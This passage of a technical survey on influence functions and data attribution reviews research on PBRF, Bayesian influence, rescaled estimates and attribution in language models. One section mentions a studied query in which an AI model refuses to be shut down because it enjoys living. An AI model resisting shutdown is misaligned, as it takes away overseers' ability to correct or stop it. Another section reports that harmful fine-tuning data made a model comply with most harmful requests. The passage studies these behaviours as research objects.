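| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
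| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network at the top is the kind Koh and Liang used, and their good result held up only for the most influential images. The correlations dropped considerably for training images with lower scores.

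Each figure in the table comes from one test image, so the overall decline from small to large networks is more reliable than any single figure. Weight decay had no consistent benefit here. On CIFAR-10, turning it off raised ResNet18's correlation for the highest-loss image from 0.42 to 0.69 but lowered LeNet's from 0.69 to 0.09.

The last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, and the correlations for both test images were below 0.15. But a control cast doubt on the retraining results. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all the photographs, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggested removing groups of images rather than single ones at this scale.

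### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that most of the disagreement doesn't come from errors in the estimates. They went from full retraining to the computed influence score in five steps and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each one:

1. **Warm start.** Retraining begins from the trained parameters instead of the original starting point. In the example with A and C, this is the difference between predicting 4 and predicting 2.
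2. **Proximity.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters.
3. **Non-convergence.** Further training would change an unfinished model even with all the data. Suppose training on all four documents had stopped at (0.5, 1). Finishing it would raise the first parameter to 1, while finishing it without A would lower the parameter to 0. Comparing the unfinished model with the one trained without A shows a fall of 0.5, although A's absence makes a difference of 1.
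4. **Linearisation.** The formula extends a straight line from the trained parameters.
5. **Solver error.** The stochastic method only approximates the inverse Hessian.

For each of several models, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. All five differences were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, the first three dominated, and the last two were usually at least ten times smaller. Non-convergence mattered most in a two-layer language model trained for only ten epochs.

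Bae and colleagues' results conflict with the earlier ones on two points. Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters gave similar results, but Bae and colleagues found that this choice was one of the largest sources of disagreement. They also found no strong relationship with depth. Both groups found that weight decay helps.

### The proximal Bregman response function

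If influence functions don't approximate retraining, it would be useful to know what they do approximate. Bae and colleagues wrote down an objective that builds in the first three differences. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training had finished, and let $f(\theta,x_i)$ be the model's output for document $i$. The *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF) for removing document $z$ gives the parameters that minimise

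$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\hat\theta,x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac1n\,\ell(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac\lambda2\,\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

starting from $\hat\theta$.

The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training documents close to what they were. It measures the change with a *Bregman divergence*, which is the loss at the new output minus a straight-line extrapolation from the old one:

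$$D_i(y,\hat y)=L_i(y)-L_i(\hat y)-\nabla L_i(\hat y)^\top(y-\hat y)$$

Here $L_i(y)$ is the loss on document $i$ when the model outputs $y$. If the loss is half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, minimising the first term amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. In both cases, the trained parameters already minimise this term, so unfinished training alone does not cause them to move.

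The second term rewards a higher loss on $z$, which moves the parameters opposite to the direction in which training on $z$ had moved them. The third term penalises movement away from $\hat\theta$, with damping $\lambda$. The damped influence function, with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian, is a first-order approximation to the result.

In the original four-document model, the PBRF without damping gives (0, 1) when A is removed, exactly as refitting does. In neural networks, the PBRF and retraining give different results. The next table shows rank correlations between influence estimates and three kinds of measured change in test loss, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

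| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

LeNet looks better on ordinary correlation, at 0.93 with the PBRF. The two retraining columns are noisy because they use only 20 deletions per network and one retraining run per deletion, so the −0.51 for VGG13 probably means little. The high correlations with the PBRF are partly expected, because Bae and colleagues designed it to match the formula. But they show that the straight-line approximation and the solver caused little error, which wasn't obvious beforehand.

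### Is that good enough for attribution?

Bae and colleagues think the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is good enough for many purposes. Someone searching for mislabelled examples doesn't need to know exactly how a retrained network would behave, and the effect of extra training is only a nuisance. The PBRF also suits questions about a particular finished model, such as which documents a prediction still depends on.

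The PBRF is much less suitable for finding where the model learned something. In the example with only A and C, it gives no change when A is removed, because the model already fits A perfectly, but a model trained from (0, 0) without A would never have learned what A taught. Networks that train for many epochs can fit some documents almost this well, so the case is plausible. The document that taught the model a memorised fact could therefore get a score near zero.

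The PBRF also depends on the damping, so changing $\lambda$ changes the quantity being estimated. It is still a common reference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* checked EK-FAC against an objective of this kind as a local substitute for retraining, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) uses the PBRF to judge estimates for whole groups of documents.

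### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues still used retraining as the standard, but they predicted changes in the distribution of outcomes across training runs rather than the outcome of each run. They define a document's *distributional influence* as the difference between the distribution of a model's output on the query when trained with the document and the distribution when trained without it. The difference can be a change in the average, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would make training runs agree more closely while barely changing the average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

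To get approximate samples of retrained models, they can shift each trained model's parameters by $\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ instead of differentiating through the whole run.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports this shortcut. They take the exact derivative of a training run with respect to a document's weight, as MAGIC does and SOURCE approximates, and let training continue with a shrinking learning rate. If the parameters settle into a local minimum, the derivative approaches the influence formula, except for a component along flat directions. The loss doesn't have to be convex or have only one minimum, but the proof requires some technical conditions, including that the document's gradient has no component along the flat directions. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the derivative and the influence estimate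 rose to about 90% late in training.

This suggests another reading of the fragility results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy rather than broken, and report that common attribution methods approximate the distribution of its results well.

Noise surely explains some of the low correlations, but it can't explain all of them, because the theorem concerns an infinitesimal change in weight. The example with A and C has no randomness, and the influence function still fails to predict the effect of removing A.

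### Sampling instead of inverting the Hessian

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by exploring the parameters around the trained model. They define a probability distribution that favours settings with a low training loss close to $\hat\theta$:

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i\ell(z_i,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big)$$

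The constant $\gamma$ controls how far the exploration can stray. With the sign used for influence scores here, the *Bayesian influence* of a document on a query is the covariance of their losses over this distribution:

$$I_B(z,q)=\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z,\theta),\,\ell(q,\theta)\big)$$

The covariance appears because giving $z$ more weight makes settings with a low loss on $z$ more probable. If the query's loss also tends to be low at those settings, the query's average loss falls at a rate equal to the covariance.

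When the distribution is Gaussian and both losses are nearly linear, the covariance reduces to the damped influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. Otherwise it also includes the effects of curvature. In the four-document model with $\gamma=0$, the covariance for A is 0.625, slightly closer to the actual effect of 1.5 than the classical prediction of 0.5. The difference of 0.125 comes from curvature. For B, the covariance is −0.375, which is further from the actual effect of −0.5 than the classical prediction was.

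To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues repeatedly take a small gradient step on random training documents, pull the parameters back towards $\hat\theta$ and add random noise. At each step they record the loss on every document and query of interest, so they never need a separate gradient for each document. The method also works for any kind of layer, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional ones.

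On CIFAR-10, the sampling method's linear datamodeling scores matched EK-FAC's within the margin of error, and both methods beat TRAK and plain gradient products. EK-FAC was about five times faster on that small network. The sampling method was about a hundred times faster on the largest language models tested, but that comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, and no models were retrained to check accuracy.

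Kreer and colleagues did check accuracy by retraining when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and EK-FAC did better than their method. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's loss. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how best to choose $\gamma$ and the other settings. These settings help define the distribution, so they affect both what the method measures and how accurately.

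### Correcting the size of the estimate

Even for convex losses, the influence formula makes an avoidable error by leaving the removed documents in the Hessian. A *Newton step* takes them out. If $T$ is the set of removed documents and $H_{-T}$ is the sum of the Hessians of the documents that remain, the parameters move by

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=H_{-T}^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)$$

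This is exact when the loss is quadratic, as in the four-document model, but every new set needs a new inverse. The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins instead adds up the Newton steps for removing each document alone, which produces the factor $1/(1-h)$.

The factor helps explain why influence scores can rank documents well even when they underestimate the effects. If all the documents have similar leverage, the scores are too small by about the same proportion and the order stays the same, but the order can change if leverage varies. In one of their experiments with a cat and dog classifier, influence functions ranked the sets of removed images in the wrong order, while the rescaled version remained accurate.

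If a model has no penalty on large parameters, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is that number divided by the number of documents. This is why the correction mattered most when there were few documents. With only A and C, both documents have a leverage of 1. The correction factor is then infinite and A's gradient is zero, so rescaling can't recover the missing effect.

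Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors grow. Earlier guarantees required the loss to curve upward strongly everywhere, which isn't true even of ordinary logistic regression. Theirs need this only near the end of the Newton step. For logistic regression with $d$ normally distributed features, removing $k$ random examples out of $n$ gives a typical Newton-step error in the parameters of about

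$$\frac{kd}{n^2}$$

while the influence estimate differs from the Newton step by about

$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2}$$

Both results leave out constants and logarithmic factors and assume that $n$ is much larger than $k^2$ and $d^2$. For a single example and 500 features, the second quantity is about 22 times the first, so the Newton step is much closer to retraining.

The analysis also led to a second correction, which multiplies the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$. Removing a large random set reduces the curvature in every direction, and sums of one-document estimates don't account for this. In tests on synthetic data and on film reviews, the doubly rescaled estimates and the Newton step were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large removals.

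All the guarantees and tests for rescaling concern convex models, so they apply to neural networks mainly through methods such as TRAK, which replace the network with a logistic regression before estimating influence. The guarantees and tests don't address the different minima that a network can reach.

### Do influence functions fail on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA. They then tested whether three gradient-based methods could find the training documents in the same category as a query, and compared these methods with a simple baseline that matches documents to the query using the model's internal representations.

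In one test, the training set mixed 20 harmful instruction-answer pairs with a larger number of harmless ones, and the queries were harmful requests. When 8% of the documents were harmful, harmful documents made up only 13–14% of each gradient-based method's top 20 for Llama 2, compared with 51% for the baseline. In a test with ten kinds of grammatical transformation, the gradient-based methods found 13–24% of the documents of the right kind, while the baseline found 98%. The gradient-based methods did much better on arithmetic problems, at about 85%.

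The grammar and arithmetic tests show only whether a method finds documents of the same kind as the query, which may not be the ones that caused the answer. The harmful-data test is stronger evidence because the harmful documents, as a group, clearly caused the behaviour. Llama 2 complied with about 0.5% of harmful requests after training on harmless documents alone and with 90% after training on the mixture.

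Still, Li and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about influence functions with an accurate curvature correction. Two of the three methods, the plain gradient product and Koh and Liang's stochastic method, found shares of relevant documents that never differed by more than three percentage points, so the stochastic method's correction can't have had much effect. The third was DataInf, and Wei and colleagues found that its scores were nearly the same as gradient products. Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC.

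"Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?" attributes the poor results of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged and, most fundamentally, the fact that changes in parameters needn't correspond to changes in behaviour. Later work supports the finding of poor results better than it supports the third explanation. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test on Gemma-2B, EK-FAC did no better than guessing, while MAGIC predicted the losses accurately by tracking the parameter changes exactly. At least in that setting, the parameter changes carried enough information to predict the query's loss, but the standard approximations failed to capture it.

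## Which documents do the scores pick out in language models?

Influence scores for single documents can be very inaccurate, but the top-ranked documents may still show what kind of text a model learned from. Researchers have examined such rankings for role-play, mathematics, facts and grammar. The results depend on the model's size and the type of query, and some also depend on how the method sums over a document's tokens.

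### From shared words to shared themes

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse and colleagues compared rankings across four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries were answers from an AI assistant, but the influence calculations used only pretrained models. They therefore provide evidence about how a response became available before fine-tuning, but little about why the assistant chose it.

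In one query, the assistant refuses to be shut down because it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution and contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer wants its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

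The contrast was similar for a word problem about selling clips. The example document for the smallest model was a legal text about the clips that hold up a lift, while the one for the largest model was a worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

Grosse and colleagues also took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. This is better evidence of abstraction than the individual examples, because a Korean query shares hardly any words with an English passage.

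Simple facts were an exception. For a query stating that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, highly influential passages contained the answer even with the smallest model.

Later authors have summarised these findings in opposite ways. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives both summaries, stating in one place that surface features drive the scores and in another that the scores pick out more abstract structure in larger models. The first summary fits the 810-million-parameter model, and the second fits the 52-billion-parameter one.

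Both summaries rest largely on reading selected passages. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They couldn't tell whether such passages reflected an error or a real effect. For a programming query, they printed the third remaining passage because it was interesting. But they also asked crowdworkers to read the top passages for seven queries, and the crowdworkers found most of the passages relevant.

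No single passage had much influence. A score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7. In eight queries to the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Influence was still uneven, with the top 1% of passages supplying between 12% and 52% of the positive total in the 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. When Grosse and colleagues tried six famous quotations, the top passages for each contained the exact text, unlike those for the assistant's usual answers.

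### Word order

The rankings also showed a limitation. For a query stating that the first president of the United States was George Washington, the influential passages consistently mentioned the office before the name.

Grosse and colleagues wrote sentences about an invented country and measured how much each would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after a prompt asking for the first president of Astrobia. Sentences that gave the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded, but sentences that gave the name first had much less. Deleting the office from those name-first sentences did not change their influence, so it came from the name alone.

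The same pattern held for translation. English text followed by its Mandarin translation influenced an English-to-Mandarin query far more than the Mandarin followed by the English. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order cut influence by at least a factor of ten, although in the one example they print it fell only from 0.116 to 0.030.

They suggest an explanation based on the model's layers. A model begins interpreting the text so far in its lower layers and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. A sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" therefore trains the lower layers to handle the name and the upper layers to predict the office. The query needs the lower layers to handle the office and the upper layers to predict the name, and the layers share no parameters. This is only a hypothesis. Influence functions describe small changes around the final parameters,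 so a model might still learn to reverse a fact over longer training.

### Answers and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same type of influence function to study whether models retrieve the answers to mathematical problems or learn general methods. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. Both models had reasoning questions about the slope between two points. The smaller model also had questions on two-step arithmetic, and the larger one had questions on solving linear equations.

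For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Ruis and colleagues expected the larger model's factual figure to be lower because its questions were more obscure, such as what year a particular library opened.

The data did contain answers to individual steps of some reasoning questions. A search of part of the sample found such answers for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents ranked below the top 500.

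Highly ranked documents often described the method. Across the slope questions, Ruis and colleagues found 7 documents that calculate a slope in code and 13 that give the equation. At least one of these documents was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

Across all 5 million documents, the scores for one reasoning question also tended to correlate with the scores for others of the same type. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with other slope questions that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no correlation. Shared wording could have produced this result, so Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the original correlation seemed to come from the way the steps were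 formatted.

This is good evidence that the models learned procedures, at least for simple mathematics. The main uncertainty is that Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the pretraining data, so they might have missed rare documents that influence reasoning the most. They think this unlikely, partly because the problems were so simple and the top documents so relevant.

Ruis and colleagues ranked only pretraining documents and list fine-tuning data as a subject for future work, so their conclusion doesn't cover fine-tuning. However, *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which introduces a method for finding update directions that many documents share, cites the study as showing that fine-tuning mainly teaches procedures.

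### Influential documents that don't state the fact

The most influential documents for a factual question often don't state the answer, as the comparison of TrackStar with BM25 showed. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that as models grew and trained on more text, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

Many of the other influential passages strengthened the model's general expectations about a type of relation, a common answer or a name. For example, if the query is about which country Carleton College is in, a passage about other American colleges would make "USA" a more likely answer without mentioning Carleton.

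Such expectations matter most when a model doesn't know the fact. The 8-billion-parameter model answered only 32.4% of the full set of factual prompts correctly, but Chang and colleagues measured influence on the true answer even when the model would not have given it. For some queries, the scores therefore show which documents would improve the model's guess.

When a model has learned the fact, a passage stating it may also score low because the model already predicts the important words, so training on the passage would change the model little.

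### Repeated facts and distractors

Yu and colleagues take the invented facts for their tests from a benchmark called CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), in which they can change one property of the training data at a time. In one task, the documents about each made-up function state its value in different formats, such as a tutorial, a set of software tests or a reference page. The queries use wording that none of these documents contain.

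The main experiments used 50 functions, with 1 to 50 documents for each. The correct documents for a query always made up one-fiftieth of the set, so random guessing would give a Recall@N of 0.02 however many documents each function had.

As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. On a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects into queues, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well on both tasks because it could match distinctive words.

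Yu and colleagues then added *distractors*, one for each document about a function. These copied the wording of the queries but described different functions. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's also fell. This result is harder to interpret because each distractor ends with the same value as one of the real functions. Training on a distractor could make that value a more likely answer to a similarly worded query, so some of what the benchmark counts as error may be real influence.

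### Why confident predictions have small gradients

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the loss function. Language models usually train with *cross-entropy*, which is $-\log p$ for a token that the model predicted with probability $p$. Let $u$ be the log-odds of that token:

$$u=\log\frac{p}{1-p}\quad\text{so that}\quad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}\quad\text{and}\quad -\log p=\log\!\big(1+e^{-u}\big)$$

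Differentiating the last expression with respect to $u$ gives

$$-\frac{e^{-u}}{1+e^{-u}}=-(1-p)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta(-u)$$

The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the negative log-odds but is $1-p$ times as long, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right token. It is a hundredth as long when $p$ is 0.99 and four fifths as long when $p$ is 0.2. The same factor appeared in Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, where confidently classified examples had little influence.

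In a document about an invented function, the most important token is the value the function returns. Once the model has learned the fact, it predicts this token confidently, so the token's gradient almost vanishes. Words that are hard to predict but irrelevant to the query keep most of their gradient. A document's gradient averages over all its tokens, so it loses useful information, an effect Yu and colleagues call *dilution*.

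They tried two remedies. The first replaces the cross-entropy gradient of each token with the log-odds gradient. A document's score is made up of separate scores for its tokens, and the second remedy averages only the ten highest. The table gives the recall of plain gradient products with 50 documents per function and distractors.

| Gradient | All tokens | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
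| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Making both changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all the tasks. The gradients therefore contained the necessary information, and repetition alone can't explain the earlier failures. On the sorting task, cross-entropy had given the highest token scores to the names of objects, while log-odds favoured the words that stated the outcome. One relevant document moved from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

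Yu and colleagues also tested the first remedy on real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining, as Park and colleagues had done. With the largest removals, log-odds increased the fall in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the fall increased from 30% to 46% with both remedies. Restricting the score to ten tokens made little difference here, at most six points in either direction. TRAK's initial 8% is surprisingly low, since Park and colleagues had reported 34%. Part of the gap may be because they averaged over several models, while Yu and colleagues used one.

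The log-odds score no longer estimates the influence that Koh and Liang defined. Training uses cross-entropy, so one more step on a token that the model already predicts would change little. Removing the factor $1-p$ gives weight to what the model could have learned from a document before it could predict the token. That seems sensible when the aim is to find where a fact came from, and the retraining results support it.

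The factor might also have affected Ruis and colleagues' rankings. A trained model assigns a probability close to 1 to "21" after "3 × 7 =", so a document containing this step would have a small gradient at that token. This could be one reason documents containing the answers to arithmetic steps ranked so low, but it wouldn't explain why documents about slopes ranked so high.

### Removing a property and looking for its source

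With ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which documents taught a model something. Sindlinger and colleagues dealt with this by training pairs of models. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence in which their filters detected it. They trained one model on the full corpus and the other on the filtered corpus, then kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The difference suggests that the removed sentences were responsible for the correct answers, so they checked whether influence scores from the full model could find those sentences.

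The models had the same design as GPT-2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammatical query paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differed in one respect. A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. For the model trained on the most text, the next table shows the best precision among the top ten sentences, which is the share of those ten that came from the removed set.

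| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Best precision of an influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Question structure | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |

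Reflexive pronouns are an easy case for BM25, which got a perfect result on them. The two sentences differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves little except a search for the word "himself". The influence methods also relied on the subtraction for two of the patterns, reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right sentences. This is a practical limitation, because an engineer tracing an unexpected output may have no matching incorrect sentence to compare it with.

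K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns, and cosine similarity between uncorrected gradients was consistently the weakest. When K-FAC ranked a sentence highly even though it lacked the full pattern, the sentence often contained part of it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself".

Facts were harder. For these, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both of the things a fact connects, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one. Of the facts with enough support in the Wikipedia data, the model trained on the full data got about 660 right, and the filtered model failed to produce only 261 of these. The filter probably missed some supporting sentences that used other names, but the models may also have inferred answers from related facts. The best method's precision was 26% for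 the 261 facts and 35% for the only 52 that qualified in a more general corpus.

For the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in its top ten mentioned just one of the two things, and only 19% mentioned both. Others expressed the relation without the right answer, such as a sentence about the capital of a different country. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date at the start of a report. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text.

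The single mentions could be evidence of how models guess, since a frequently mentioned city is a good guess for a capital. They could also be mistakes by the method. Precision can't distinguish between these explanations, because a sentence without the chosen property counts as wrong whether or not it affected the answer.

### Indirect evidence for grammar

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested sentences of this kind by removing them from the training data. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in 67-million-parameter models trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they ranked the training sentences by influence using EK-FAC and dropped direct examples from the ranking using hand-written rules. They then removed the top 60,000 sentences left in the ranking, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting parameters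 with the data in the same order.

For all 15 patterns and all five versions of the model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra fall ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The test pairs were separate from those used to compute the scores.

Shared vocabulary explains little of the effect. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest did less damage. The influential sentences were only slightly more similar to the queries in vocabulary than random sentences were, but much more similar in grammatical structure. For the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, the influential sentences met the structural conditions in the rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

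The drop in accuracy was also specific to the pattern. Removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's influential sentences lowered it by 0.3 points.

For the five patterns with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of them hurt less than removing the indirect evidence. This doesn't mean that direct examples matter less in general, because Dai and colleagues chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high scores, and other direct examples remained in the corpus.

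How indirect the evidence is depends on the rules used to separate direct from indirect examples. The rule for one pattern requires a clause between the subject and the verb, as in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", where the pronoun has to agree with "patients" and not with "couch". The influential sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has no such clause, so it counted as indirect, even though it shows a plural subject with a plural pronoun. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples were wrongly counted as indirect.

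The largest falls generally came in patterns that the models had barely learned. On one of these, the original models were right only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test sentences come from the same templates as the queries, so some of the falls may reflect a preference for particular templates more than knowledge of grammar.

Even with these reservations, the experiment is strong evidence that influence scores can find text that affects a behaviour without containing it. But it supports the scores only for sets of 60,000 sentences, not for single sentences.

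## Why can single-document scores miss what many documents teach together?

When many documents teach the same thing, removing just one has little effect on the model, so the sum of their separate effects can be far smaller than the effect of removing them all.

In a simple example, a model has a single parameter $\theta$ and predicts $\theta$ for every input. Nine of its ten training documents have the target $y=1$, and one has $y=0$. The loss on each document is $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$, so the best fit is the mean of the targets, 0.9.

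Removing one of the nine documents lowers the fit from 0.9 to 8/9, a change of about −0.011. The influence function gives a close estimate of −0.01, which is the document's gradient (−0.1) divided by the average curvature (1) and the number of documents (10). Removing all nine leaves only the document with $y=0$, so the fit drops from 0.9 to 0. The nine influence estimates add up to only −0.09, a tenth of the real change.

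| Documents removed | Sum of influence estimates | Actual change in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.011 |
| 5 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| 8 | −0.08 | −0.4 |
| 9 | −0.09 | −0.9 |

Better estimates for single documents wouldn't help much. Even the nine exact leave-one-out effects add up to only −0.1.

As in the four-document model, the error comes from treating the curvature as fixed. The gradients of the nine documents add up to −0.9. The influence function divides this sum by 10, the total curvature of all ten documents, and gives −0.09. A Newton step divides it by 1, the curvature of the one remaining document, and gives the exact answer, −0.9.

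Repetition makes the problem worse. With 99 documents that have $y=1$ and one that has $y=0$, the fit is 0.99 and each of the 99 has a gradient of only −0.01. Their influence estimates add up to −0.0099, but removing them all changes the fit by −0.99. The group's estimated effect is about a ninth of what it was with nine documents, even though its real effect is slightly larger. Small gradients on well-learned documents also contributed to the loss of recall when documents repeat a fact.

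### Real groups in logistic regression

The example is extreme because it removes nearly all the evidence for one answer. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured the error in such sums on real data. They used logistic regression on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 training examples each: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease.

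They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups whose members would change the model in similar ways. Some groups shared a feature value, some came from clusters of similar inputs or similar gradients, and some had strongly positive or strongly negative influence on a test example. For comparison, they drew random groups from one class or from the whole dataset. This gave about 1,700 groups per dataset, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

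The sums ranked the groups well, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of 0.89 to 0.99. This held whether Koh and colleagues measured the change in a test prediction, in a test example's loss or in the loss on the removed group. The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate and usually too small.

The one exception was groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test example. Koh and colleagues' analysis suggests why. They split most of the error into two parts, one from the change in the training data's curvature and one from the curvature of whatever is being predicted. A test example's loss curves upwards, so the second part always makes the actual change more positive. This adds to the underestimate when removal raises the loss, but counteracts it when removal lowers the loss. In the four-document model, the same two errors cancelled exactly for document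 B.

Koh and colleagues also showed that good rankings aren't guaranteed. If a group consists of identical copies of one example, the Newton estimate of its effect on a prediction is the influence estimate multiplied by $1/(1-h)$. This is the same factor as in rescaled influence functions, except that $h$ is the leverage of the whole group. For the nine documents, $h$ is 0.9 and the factor is 10. For nine copies among a thousand documents with the same input, the factor is about 1.01. Two groups with equal influence estimates can therefore have very different effects. Koh and colleagues used this to build a small dataset where the correlation is low. In another dataset, they chose pairs of examples and a test input for which the predicted and Newton effects could have opposite signs.

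The paper leaves open why real datasets behave so much better. Penalizing large parameters helps because the penalty adds curvature that remains when the documents are removed, and the correlation generally rose as the penalty increased. The experiments don't cover neural networks.

The estimates were also useful for groups already in the data. In the chemical-disease dataset, which was labelled by 28 simple rules, the rules that labelled more examples had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, the estimates had a rank correlation with retraining of between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker wrote didn't predict that worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, which had a negative influence on test performance overall.

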